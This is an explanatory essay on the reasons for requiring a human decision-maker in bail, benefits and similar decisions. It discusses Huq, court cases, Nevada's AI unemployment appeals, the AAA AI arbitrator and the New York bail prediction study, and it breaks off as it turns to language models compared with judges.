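# Why Require a Human Decision-Maker? How to Separate and Test the Reasons

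## What it means to require a human decision

Many laws, courts and campaign groups demand that a person, not a machine, make or approve certain decisions about other people, such as whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, whether a family gets help with housing, or whether an applicant gets a job. The demand is older than modern AI. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq traces it to a 1978 French statute that barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on an automated profile. People make the demand for different reasons, and often don't say which.

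Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil that shows how the reasons overlap. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas failed an automated background check that crawled the web for data about her, and lost her chance at federal housing assistance. One employee then took the trouble to investigate and found that the check had flagged her by mistake.

The employee clearly did something valuable, but it is harder to say what, because Taylor got three things at once. The first was a correct answer, which a better background check would also have supplied. The second was some attention to Taylor's situation, which a program that collects data about applicants does not give in any ordinary sense. The third was a person who had judged the case, whom Taylor could ask for an explanation and could blame if the answer was wrong. The story alone can't show which of these Taylor was entitled to.

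An *instrumental reason* to require a human depends on the results the human brings about, such as fewer errors or more public trust. An *intrinsic reason* would remain even if a machine's results were equally good. When California proposed to replace money bail with a risk assessment tool, a state judge quoted by Huq objected that technology cannot replace the depth of judges' knowledge and experience. This is most naturally an instrumental reason, because the objection would no longer apply if a tool did as well as experienced judges. Elie Mystal (2026), in the Nation essay *What Happens When "Your Honor" Is a Robot?*, writes that the process of deciding is as crucial to justice as the decision itself. This is closer to an intrinsic reason, although an open process also helps people catch mistakes, so part of its value is instrumental.

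People sometimes press for human judgement and get worse results. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city did so under pressure from the community, and that the human choices it returned to had a far lower hit rate. The change left residents worse off if they wanted the defective pipes found, but if they wanted something else from the process, we can't judge from the hit rate whether they were right to want it.

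### Why the timing of human judgement matters

An *automated decision* is a decision about a particular person that takes effect without a human judging that case. The definition is limited to judgement of the particular case because every machine decision involves some human judgement. Huq describes where it enters. Engineers choose the kind of model, such as a neural network (layers of simple connected units that transform numbers) or a large set of decision trees, and each kind is more likely to pick up some patterns than others. They choose how many layers to build and how to connect them. They also select the data from which the model learns, and people label the examples. The data also record past human behaviour. For example, past arrests reflect whatever police officers assumed about race and crime, and a model trained on them can reproduce those assumptions. After launch, people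 still maintain the system and correct its output.

European data protection law gives people a right not to face certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". Read literally, that phrase covers no decisions, because people design every automated system. If any human contribution were enough, every machine decision would meet the requirement for human involvement, including the background check that shut Taylor out.

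Huq concludes that the demand for a human decision only has content if it is a demand for human judgement *after* the machine has classified the particular person. To someone in Taylor's position, the fact that an engineer once tuned the machine is "cold comfort, or no comfort at all". Huq compares this to the lawyers' distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule because the legislature fixes its content before anyone drives, whereas "drive with reasonable care" is a standard because a court works out what it required after the accident. Similarly, a person who asks for a human decision wants some of the judging done after the facts of their own case are known.

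Huq asks why the timing should matter if the earlier judgement was good, and says that without an answer the right would amount to something like an aesthetic preference. The law professor Rebecca Crootof (2019) offers one answer in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*. The people who design a system work at one time, in one place and in one culture, and the system may apply their judgement in quite different ones. A person who looks at the case at the end can notice what the designers did not foresee. This seems right, but it is an instrumental reason, and it gets weaker as machines get better at handling cases that nobody foresaw.

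### Four positions a person can hold

Even when the timing is fixed, "a human decision" doesn't specify what the person does. The usual term is *human in the loop*, which means that a machine sorts or recommends in each case and a person can change the outcome of that case. People use the term loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that people apply it both to someone who labels training examples for a model and to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation.

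Baum and Laux propose to sort the arrangements by cause and effect, and their test amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If nothing comes out, the person is a gate. If the machine's output goes ahead anyway, the person is at most a switch, able to redirect a process that runs without them. They illustrate the difference with two neighbouring steps on an older scale of automation. At one step the computer acts if the human approves. At the next it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. The scale treats this as one more small increase in automation, yet a reviewer who falls asleep stops everything in the first arrangement and stops nothing in the second. (Baum and Laux keep "in the loop" for gates and call the switches "on the loop", which is narrower than common usage.)

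For the person affected, meaning the person whose liberty, benefits, job, treatment or life the decision concerns, four positions are worth keeping apart.

| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing | Does a human judge this case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | Weighs the case and reaches the outcome, perhaps with a machine's score to hand | There is no decision | Yes |
| Approves | Accepts, changes or rejects an outcome that the machine proposes | There is no decision if sign-off is compulsory; with a mere veto, the proposal goes through | Yes, if the person really looks |
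| Hears appeals | Reconsiders a machine's decision when the person affected objects | The machine's decision stands | Only for those who appeal |
| Oversees the system | Audits results, sets limits, corrects the machine or switches it off | The machine's decisions stand | No |

A right of appeal leaves the first decision automated. How much this matters depends on whether that decision has already taken effect. Baum and Laux make a similar point about review in general. They argue that whether a human can step in before the output takes effect matters more than how many hours or days pass. A claimant whose payments continue until the appeal is over is in a different position from one whose payments stop during it, even if the same official hears both appeals and takes equally long.

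Oversight of the whole system is even further from what Taylor got. Someone who reads the logs each week, or who fixes in advance what the machine may do, shapes later decisions but cannot change one that has already taken effect. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. No passenger could intervene in time, but a person can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. An overseer may well prevent more errors than any other human in the process, because one repair can correct thousands of later cases. Oversight could therefore be the best role for a human if the reason for requiring one is accuracy, but it does not serve the aim of giving each person affected someone who listens to them.

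Real arrangements combine these positions. Crootof mentions proposals in which a machine makes the first assessment and a human hears the appeal with a machine's help.

### What machine decision-makers can do at the end of 2026

Most of the older debate concerns statistical scores. To build one, developers collect records of many past cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm finds a function that predicts the outcome from the recorded facts as reliably as possible. Given a new person's record, the function returns a probability or a category, such as "dangerous" or "not dangerous". The prediction rests on correlations and doesn't show what causes the outcome. American states have used such tools in bail decisions and to sort welfare recipients, and the federal tax authority uses one to predict fraud. These scores rank people using only their records, without questioning anyone, so a fact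 that nobody entered has no effect.

Writing about this technology in 2020, Huq considered machine decisions plausible only for high-volume predictions with plenty of historical data. These included welfare, hiring, bail and parts of sentencing, but not most civil and criminal trials. Huq found it difficult to see how "machine judges" could work in hard cases. Crootof had also thought a general AI judge infeasible without a breakthrough in machine intelligence.

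Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in reply, have removed that limit. They can read a person's account in whatever words the person chose, generate questions about what is missing, apply a statute to the answers and write out reasons. Institutions that settle disputes have begun to build on these abilities.

In Nevada, someone who appeals a decision on unemployment benefits gets a hearing, usually by video, before a state-employed referee. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) describes how a Google system compares the hearing transcript with state and federal law and relevant cases, then recommends a decision for the referee to verify. According to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, from early 2026, the referee must sign off on the ruling, and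 the state's employment agency does not ask claimants for their consent. An opinion column in The Nevada Independent has since described the tool as in use.

The contract requires the system to be right nine times out of ten, as judged by state workers. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents, but the agency's director says the agency has fixed these faults. Officials expect the system to draft a ruling in five minutes, while a referee working alone takes between ten minutes and several hours. Checking the draft can add ten to thirty minutes, so the simplest appeals may well take longer with the system than without it.

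The American Arbitration Association, a private body that settles disputes outside the courts, divides the work differently. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025) describes a system for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone, without live witnesses. Both parties have to opt in. The system summarises each side's submissions, and the parties confirm that the summary is accurate. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record. The parties never see this draft. A human arbitrator reviews it, revises it as needed and issues the final award, which the Association stresses is the arbitrator's own.

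In Taylor's case one employee supplied the answer, the attention and the responsibility, but these two systems divide them between human and machine. In Nevada a human conducts the hearing and a machine drafts the answer. In the arbitration scheme a machine also processes each side's case first, and the parties correct any errors it makes about their case. In both systems, a human signs the decision and is responsible for it. There is a real worry that signing off on so much machine work may not amount to judgement. As a Nevada state senator told the Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it."

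In February 2026, Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, said that human judges "must be central to final justice decisions affecting people's lives", according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026). In April, he predicted that programs would be able to decide many routine cases "as reliably as human judges", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"* (2026). These views are consistent if there is a reason other than reliability to have a human judge. Anyone who holds both views about the same routine cases has to say what that reason is. In 2020, people could put off that question for most trials because no machine could have conducted one.

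Huq considers four families of justification for a right to a human decision and finds that none of them supports it in general. Huq argues that people should instead have a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one from a system that builds in due process, privacy and equality. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, took up the argument in 2024 in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. Coglianese insists on comparing machines with human decision-making as it actually is, including overloaded offices that treat claimants coldly or leave them waiting for years. The argument may not apply to fundamental value choices. Coglianese expects that people may in time start to demand a right to a *machine* decision. Coglianese points to the online marketplace eBay, where buyers and sellers who use a fully automated tool to settle disputes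 are apparently more likely to come back than customers who never had a dispute. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from shoppers who can take their business elsewhere, which a person facing jail or the loss of an income usually can't do.

Huq and Coglianese would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. Others, including Mystal, argue that this leaves out what people are owed, because a machine can compute a result without anyone listening to their argument.

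## How to tell which kind of reason is being given

Two people can agree on every fact about a machine's performance and still disagree about whether it should decide, if one of them cares about errors and the other cares about being heard. The *substitution test* helps to find out which it is. Imagine a machine that does as well as a person on some stated measure, and ask whether the objection to the machine remains. It works best in a fixed order:

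1. Write the demand as "a human must decide because ...", and finish the sentence.
2. Suppose that a machine makes no more errors than a human would, and that the same people bear them. If the objection disappears, it was about accuracy.
3. Suppose also that people feel as well treated by the machine and comply with its decisions as readily. If the objection disappears now, it was about psychological effects, which are still instrumental.
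4. Go back to the human and take away their power, so that they are present but can't change the outcome. If this would satisfy the demand, it was about appearance.

An objection that survives both the accuracy step and the feelings step gives an intrinsic reason, with one qualification that comes up below.

The sentence is hard to finish, and people often just repeat the demand. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave explained the European right as a response to the risk that automation would "diminish the role played by persons" in important decisions. Huq calls this a tautology because it doesn't explain why persons should have that role.

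The accuracy step includes who bears the errors because two procedures can make the same number of mistakes but spread them differently. Suppose judges wrongly jail 50 people from each of two neighbourhoods, while a machine would wrongly jail 90 from the first and 10 from the second. The total is 100 either way, but with the machine, people in the first neighbourhood could complain that they bear most of the errors.

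The feelings step is easy to misapply, because a feeling can be a response to something the person values for other reasons. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* opens with a student who is proud of her creative essay and gets a perfect score, but is disappointed to learn that a computer graded it. Her teachers could have prevented the disappointment by never telling her, but she would hardly regard that as a solution if she wanted a person to read her essay. So we have to ask whether removing the feeling would also remove the complaint, rather than only imagine that nobody feels bad.

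### Four real demands

Huq cites an American nurses' union campaign with the slogan "When It Matters Most, Insist on a Registered Nurse". The slogan gives no reason, but the natural one to supply is that a nurse will notice what the technology misses. That is a claim about accuracy, and it would not count against a system that missed no more than nurses do. Some patients may also want comfort, which belongs to the feelings step. A union has its members' jobs to protect too, and if that is the reason, the objection is stronger when the machine is flawless.

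In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score but held that it may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. One of the defendant's complaints was that the score drew on general data about groups. Suppose we finish the sentence with "because the score describes people like the defendant, and not the defendant". This could mean that the score misses facts about the individual, in which case a more accurate score would help. It could also mean that it is wrong to decide what happens to someone based on how other people behaved, however accurate the prediction. We can't determine from the test alone which of these a speaker means, but we can use it to work out what to ask them.

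The UK Supreme Court's *Osborn v The Parole Board* (2013) takes longer to sort because the court gave several reasons at once. Three prisoners had asked for an oral hearing before the Parole Board, which assesses whether prisoners are safe to release. The Board refused each request after a panel read the papers and decided against release. The government had recalled one of the prisoners, Michael Osborn, to prison on the day it released him, after he reached his hostel 20 minutes late. He disputed much of the official account. In 2009–10, the Board sent only 145 of 12,388 recall cases to an oral hearing.

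Lord Reed, writing for a unanimous court, held that fairness required a hearing in all three cases. Humans had made all of these decisions, but we can still run the same test by imagining that the paper procedure makes no more errors than a hearing would.

Several of the court's reasons then no longer apply. Lord Reed wrote that fair procedures tend to produce better decisions, because the decision-maker receives all the relevant information and can test it properly. He also doubted that deciding cases on paper saves money, since a wrong assessment of risk can keep a safe prisoner in jail or release a dangerous one. The court treats the rule of law as a separate value, but its argument is that listening to people promotes "congruence" between what officials do and what the law requires. A procedure that followed the law as closely without listening would achieve the same congruence, so this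 reason is also about accuracy, as long as we count mistakes of law as errors.

Another reason no longer applies once we set aside prisoners' feelings. Lord Reed cited research on the frustration, anger and despair of prisoners who think the Board's procedures are unfair, and pointed to the likely effects on rehabilitation and public safety.

The remaining reason is respect. Lord Hoffmann had said in an earlier case that a fair hearing avoids the sense of injustice a person would otherwise feel. Lord Reed preferred to start with the reason for that feeling, which is that people understand justice to require a procedure that "pays due respect to persons" whose rights are at stake. On this view, a prisoner's resentment is a response to a wrong, and soothing the resentment would not correct the wrong. Lord Reed quoted the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who contrasts applying a norm to a human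 being, who can explain themselves, with deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house.

The judgment includes a substitution test. An eighteenth-century judge remarked that God did not pass sentence on Adam before calling on him to make his defence. Lord Hoffmann explained that an omniscient God did not need Adam's evidence to decide better. If it was right to hear Adam anyway, accuracy can't be the only reason for a hearing.

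Lord Reed limited the right to a hearing to people who have something relevant or useful to say. Adam could not tell God anything new, so he would have had no such right if "useful" meant informative. The two passages are consistent only if a useful contribution is one that bears on the decision, whether or not the decision-maker already knows it. This reading also fits the court's ruling that a prisoner need not show any particular chance of success.

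A powerless listener would not satisfy the demand for respect, and courts have taken a similar view. The UK Supreme Court recalled *Hussain v United Kingdom* (1996), in which the European Court of Human Rights declined to treat the Board as a court, partly because the Board could not then order a prisoner's release. Lord Reed's reason supports a hearing, but showing that the listener has to be human takes a further argument. The single-member panels that read these prisoners' papers were human, but a study cited in the judgment called such panels "little more than a rubber stamp".

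The fourth demand comes from the Parole Board's *Practice Guidance for Referring Cases to Oral Hearings* (2013), which followed the judgment. The Board might previously have refused a hearing if settling a disputed fact would have "no material effect on the outcome", but under the guidance it was to treat the matter as "purely a question of fairness to the prisoner". Whether this reason is purely intrinsic depends on what counts as the outcome. One of the three prisoners, James Reilly, disputed parts of his record of failed drug tests and prison offences. The decision that relied on this record became final, and the government then required him to do work on his drug use and misbehaviour. A hearing might have changed that requirement even if it could not have got him released. Before we call a reason intrinsic, we should check that "the same results" covers everything the decision affects.

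### How other writers sort the reasons

Huq sorts the possible justifications into four groups according to what they are about:

- accuracy across the whole population;
- the interests of the person affected, who may want to take part or to offer reasons;
- the quality of the state's own reasoning;
- wider effects, such as a shift of power towards the state and large companies.

This sorting cuts across the line between instrumental and intrinsic reasons. In the group about the person affected, wanting to correct a mistaken record is instrumental, while wanting to take part even if nothing changes as a result is not. Even accuracy is a less personal matter than it seems. Huq notes that American courts treat it as a property of a whole system, which has to keep the risk of error acceptably low, and don't promise each person a correct result. (*Mathews v. Eldridge*, the leading American case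 on how much process the state must provide, also leans heavily on preventing errors.)

The group about state reasoning contains two complaints. The first is that machines don't give reasons. Huq replies that the state often acts without giving any, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that the people who design a machine build their reasons into it beforehand. The second complaint, from *Loomis*, is that machines judge people by statistics about groups. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walks past and sees that it is blue. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have believed it was blue.

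Huq accepts that this difference matters when a court assigns responsibility for a past act, because punishing people on evidence that doesn't depend on what they did won't deter anyone. But Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, and that most government uses of machine learning predict the future. This reply in effect treats a complaint that sounded intrinsic as an instrumental one. Someone who thinks it unjust to punish a person on group statistics, whether or not it deters anyone, won't accept that change.

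The four steps can miss wider effects. Even if a military drone chose its targets as accurately as a human operator and the public accepted it as readily, one could still object, as Huq suggests, that a human role slows things down and that without it the use of lethal drones would grow rapidly. This reason is instrumental, yet it survives both the accuracy step and the feelings step. To close the gap, one can suppose that the machine also matches the human on each further effect the speaker mentions, and call a reason intrinsic only when the speaker has no more effects to mention.

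Huq rejects all four groups as grounds for a general right to a human decision, and would instead limit machines according to what they can't do. Under these limits, machines should not decide where there is too little data or nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision involves a moral judgement. Everywhere else, Huq wants a "well-calibrated" machine, which at least doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the common standards of its industry.

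Huq's case is strongest on accuracy and weakest on the purely intrinsic claims. The legal theorist T. R. S. Allan holds that the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance rests on letting citizens take part as responsible equals. Huq concedes that legal examples probably can't refute the bluntest form of this view, and says only that it isn't compelling as a general matter. Huq gives readers who do find it compelling little reason to change their minds. Adam-Prassl, in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reaches a similar verdict about the European right, arguing that it has failed to serve any of its purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and proposes involving people "before, after, and above the loop" instead. But the right's failure to serve these purposes doesn't show that the purposes are bad.

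*Binary Governance* (Kaminski, 2019) distinguishes three rationales for regulating algorithmic decisions. The instrumental rationale is to prevent error and bias, the justificatory rationale is to check that the machine's reasoning is legitimate, and the dignitary rationale is to protect people's dignity and autonomy. Kaminski regards the instrumental rationale as dominant and links it to system-wide remedies, such as audits, technical requirements and oversight boards. But Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully meet the other two concerns.

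Huq prefers audits to reviewing cases one at a time, largely because individual review is a poor way to reduce errors. If Kaminski is right, that is enough reason to prefer audits for addressing error and bias, but not for protecting dignity or providing justification. But the rights Kaminski defends are due process rights, and a government could grant several of them, such as a right to an explanation, without having a human decide.

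The justificatory rationale includes more than one kind of reason. Some people want a machine's reasons so that they can find its mistakes, and others think the state owes reasons to anyone it coerces. Robinson (2022), in *AI and the Value of Explanations*, divides the demand for explanations along this line. Explanations are instrumentally useful because they help people challenge decisions and help developers repair systems. Explaining yourself to someone can also be a way of answering to them as a moral equal. An explanation can show that the decider acted for the right kind of reason, which matters because a correct decision based on sexist reasoning is still objectionable.

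Robert Summers's *Evaluating and Improving Legal Processes* (1974) provides a term for the intrinsic side, "process values". These are the standards by which a legal process can be good as a process whatever its results, and Summers distinguishes them from how well it produces good results. The term is useful because it leaves open who runs the process. For example, fairness to the participants might require a hearing without requiring a human to conduct it.

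Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, takes a more descriptive approach and examines how advocates and lawmakers have justified the right. Shany looks for moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. These are reasonable signs that a new right is ready for legal recognition, but a poor guide to which reason is sound, since people can support the same right for conflicting reasons.

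### What "intrinsic" does not mean

An intrinsic reason doesn't depend on further results, but it needn't claim that human judgement would be valuable even in complete isolation. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, separates these two ideas, which are easy to confuse. One distinction is between valuing a thing for its own sake and valuing it as a means to something else. The other is between a thing that has its value in itself and one that gets its value from something outside. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) gives the example of mementos. A keepsake connects its owner to someone they care about, and the owner values the connection without using it to get anything else. An exact copy could not replace it. The keepsake's value therefore depends on a relation, even though the keepsake isn't a means.

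Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen describe in *A Distinction in Value* (1999) how moral philosophers traditionally saw no difference between valuing something for its own sake and valuing it apart from its relations to other things. Korsgaard and others then argued that we can value things for their own sake because of those relations. This matters for human decisions because the most plausible intrinsic reasons are about relations. Someone might want a fellow citizen to judge them because the two live under the same laws and could change places. A critic might reply that human judgement is worthless when the judge is bored or hostile. That would identify a condition human judgement must meet to have value, but it wouldn't show that human judgement is valuable only as a means to good decisions.

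In some cases, human judgement is part of the decision itself. If a machine could determine guilt as reliably as any jury, its output would be an excellent prediction of a verdict or finding of fact, but it would not be a jury's verdict, just as a perfect opinion poll would not elect anyone. Huq observes that defendants have used the American right to a jury mainly to stop judges from finding facts in place of juries, and that a right that excludes judges from this role would seem to exclude machines even more clearly.

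This kind of necessity differs from the causal kind that Baum and Laux describe. If an office can't issue a decision without a clerk's signature, the clerk is causally necessary, but the office could drop the signature requirement and still issue the same kind of decision. A jury verdict, by contrast, can't exist without jurors. This definition doesn't justify having juries, so we can still ask why anyone should want their verdicts and put the answer through the same four steps. If juries exist to check the state's power to punish, they are a means, and some other check might do as well. If they exist because citizens should decide when to condemn a fellow citizen, a machine can't replace them, however well it performs.

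### Problems with the test

Some philosophers will say that the test can't identify any intrinsic reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes a basic form of consequentialism, on which an act's rightness depends only on whether its consequences are intrinsically better than those of the alternatives. A consequentialist can count "an official treated this person with respect" among the good consequences. A machine that shows no respect then never produces equally good results, so no reason remains that is separate from the results and could be called intrinsic.

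We can reply by restricting the list of results to those we can describe without mentioning how anyone made the decision. Errors, feelings, compliance, jobs and drone strikes all qualify. Respect in the procedure doesn't, because it is a fact about how someone made the decision. Calling respect a result anyway would only change the label, since a lower error rate still wouldn't satisfy a person who is asking for respect. There is a real disagreement, however, about how much weight respect should get. If it is one good result among many, preventing enough errors will outweigh it, but someone who thinks of a hearing as a right may deny that.

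Doubts about accuracy can also affect the thought experiment. People may agree to imagine a perfect machine but still distrust it, so that an objection about errors looks like an objection of principle. One check is to vary the error rate. If someone objects strongly to a machine that is wrong once in ten cases, mildly at once in a thousand and hardly at all at once in a million, their objection was probably about accuracy. Another check is to replace the machine with something that doesn't raise the same doubts. Nobody who accepts the story of Adam suspects God of getting the facts wrong. Or we can imagine a human clerk who reads each outcome off a fixed table. If the clerk seems just as objectionable, the complaint is about mechanical judgement, whoever does it. These checks reduce the problem but probably don't eliminate it.

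The idea of a machine that makes "no more errors" may also be incoherent, because counting errors requires a right answer, and for some moral questions it isn't clear what that would be. For example, a judge may have to decide how much risk to the public justifies keeping someone in jail, and we have no record of correct answers to that question. A language model can write arguments for an answer, but those arguments don't give us a way to count errors.

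We can often split the decision into a prediction and a moral question. Whether a defendant will turn up in court is a prediction, so the accuracy step applies as usual. How much risk is too much is a moral question, and for that we could replace "no more errors" with a weaker measure, such as whether informed people who don't know the source find the machine's answers as well argued as a good judge's. Someone who rejects every such measure can't object that machines do worse on moral questions, because they have no way to compare the answers. They can still argue that people should settle these questions themselves, but that is an intrinsic claim, which they would have to defend separately.

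### What would count against each claim

We can test an instrumental claim by measuring the effect it predicts. An intrinsic claim is compatible with any result, but we can still criticise it by checking what it implies about other cases. For example, the claim that nobody should lose money to the state unless a person has considered their case rules out automatic fines for late tax returns. Its defender can accept that, point to a relevant difference between the cases, or give up the claim. Robinson doubts that organisations can recognise anyone as a moral equal, since they have no mental states. If the objection to a machine is that it can't recognise anyone as a moral equal, the same objection applies to a standard letter from a bank for which no individual there takes responsibility.

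The ideals behind an intrinsic claim can also support automation. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) consider theories on which people are free and equal when nobody dominates them or ranks above them. They argue that these theories give strong reasons to support automated government decisions, because automation reduces officials' discretion over other people. Anyone who wants a human decision-maker for the sake of equality has to explain why being subject to an official's discretion is better than being subject to an automated decision.

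Measurement is still useful when an intrinsic claim includes a factual premise. Huq points out that the argument from dignity assumes human decision-makers respect people more than machines do, which may be false in an office that rushes through its cases.

| Claim | What bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People decide better than machines | Error rates on the same cases, and who bears the errors | A machine makes no more errors, and the same people bear them |
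| A person improves a machine's decisions | Results with and without the reviewer | Overrides add at least as many errors as they remove |
| People accept human decisions more readily | Experiments on perceived fairness; records of compliance | People rate and obey machine decisions just as well when the outcomes are the same |
| Human decisions have good wider effects, such as limiting the state's power | Comparison with other safeguards | Another safeguard works as well without a human in each case |
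| The state owes people a human hearing | Arguments about what a hearing is for, and whether the listener must be human | Its defenders accept similar decisions without a hearing, or can't say what a human listener adds |
| A person must answer for the decision | Arguments about responsibility; evidence of whether anyone really replies | Someone can answer for the decision fully without having judged the case |
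| Dignity requires human judgement | A stated meaning of dignity, applied to human and machine procedures alike | Ordinary human procedures fail the same standard and nobody objects |
| Human judgement is part of what the decision is | The reasons for having that kind of decision at all | Those reasons would support a different kind of decision equally well |

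## Testing the claim that people decide better than machines

Nobody can test the claim that people decide better than machines until its supporters say which decision they mean, which people they are comparing with which machine, what later event would show that the decision was right, and how bad each kind of mistake is.

In bail hearings, for example, a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. If the concern is whether the defendant will come back to court, the later event is whether they do. The judge can err by jailing someone who would have come back or by releasing someone who doesn't. Suppose a judge jails 100 people unnecessarily in a year and releases 50 who miss court, while a machine would jail 60 unnecessarily and release 80 who miss court. If the mistakes are equally bad, the machine does slightly better, with 140 mistakes against 150. If a missed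 court date is twice as bad as an unnecessary stay in jail, the judge does better, with a weighted total of 200 against 220. We won't learn which weighting is right from more data. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) make a similar point about the risk level at which a court should call someone "high risk".

The result also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. Defendants usually get whichever judge is on duty, so the fair comparison is normally with the average judge. The best judge is relevant only if the court can identify that judge and assign them more cases. A panel will often beat its average member, because individual quirks partly cancel out, but three judges cost about three times as much as one.

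### Experts against formulas

Psychologists were testing this claim long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts who weigh a case in their heads ("clinical" prediction) with formulas that combine the recorded facts in a fixed way ("statistical" prediction). He found between 16 and 20 usable studies, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

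William Grove and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2000, with 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly better in 63 of them, just under half, and the experts were clearly better in 8. The other 65 were roughly ties. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person, which counts against the idea that meeting someone face to face is what makes human judgement accurate.

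These studies mostly concern narrow predictions with a recorded outcome, which is where we would expect a formula to do well.

### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied roughly 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on part of the data to predict from a defendant's age, criminal history and current charges whether the defendant would misbehave if released, mainly by failing to appear in court. The algorithm builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. The researchers then tested it on cases it had not seen. Bail suited the study because judges were supposed to base their decisions on risk, not on whether a defendant deserved punishment.

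Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that if the algorithm had chosen whom to jail, misconduct could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail could have fallen by up to 41.9% with no more misconduct. They also found that the algorithm could make such gains while reducing racial disparities. However, no algorithm can satisfy every common measure of fairness at once when groups have different recorded rates of misconduct.

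These estimates are hard to make because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A crew could settle any disagreement about Flint's water pipes by digging, but there is no similar check for defendants held until trial.

A hypothetical strict judge sees 1,000 defendants, releases 700 and jails 300. Of those released, 105 miss court. A machine also jails 300, but it jails 100 people the judge released and releases 100 people the judge jailed.

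The judge released the people whom only the machine would jail, so we know how they behaved. If 40 of them missed court, jailing them would have prevented 40 failures. But we don't know how many of the people whom only the judge jailed would have missed court if released. If 10 would have, the machine's decisions would lead to 75 failures (105 − 40 + 10), fewer than the judge's 105. If 50 would have, the total would be 115, more than the judge's.

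One fix is to assume that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same record, but this can make the machine look better than it is. A judge may have jailed someone because of a fact that the record leaves out, such as a remark in court about leaving the state, in which case two defendants with the same record are not equally risky. Researchers who studied a sentencing tool in Virginia made much the same assumption, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe.

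Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem. New York assigned cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges were much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge sees another 1,000 defendants and releases 900 of them, of whom 150 miss court. Because we know whether each of the 900 missed court, we can have the machine rank them by risk and jail the riskiest 200. That brings the total in jail to 300, the same as for the strict judge.

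| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Machine, starting from the lenient judge's releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailed | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| Released | 700 | 900 | 700 |
| Missed court | 105 | 150 | 70 |

The machine's column assumes that 80 of the 150 people who missed court are among the 200 it jails. A real study would take this number from court records. Defendants must be randomly assigned to judges, because otherwise the lenient judge might have received lower-risk defendants.

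The method tests only the choice of whom else to jail after the lenient judge has finished. The machine keeps the lenient judge's first 100 jailings, including any that depended on facts outside the record. The method also can't show what those 100 people would have done if released, so the study had to try a range of assumptions for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. The 24.7% is therefore a careful estimate rather than a measurement.

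The study also helps explain how judges go wrong. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the stricter judges jailed extra people from across the whole range of risk, not just more of the riskiest defendants. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Even an algorithm trained to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges. It learned their general pattern without the variation from case to case, so some of the human error was probably inconsistency.

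Later work makes the result less sweeping. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's gave better results where such mistakes occurred, but whether replacing all of their decisions helped depended on how one weighs jail against misconduct. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) stress in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that misconduct is hard for anyone to predict. Courts' pretrial tools score between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of how well they rank people by risk, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect.

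Some algorithms make worse decisions than people. The Public Safety Assessment, a score that American courts use, adds up points for nine facts about the defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which its recommendations misclassified more people than judges who had not seen them did, and were unnecessarily harsh about cash bail. The New York study shows what a good algorithm could do, but most of the tools in use are simple formulas like the Public Safety Assessment and may perform quite differently.

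### Language models against judges and caseworkers

A bail score is only a prediction, but language models can also address the legal question. Researchers have begun to give them the same case papers that human judges received in earlier experiments.

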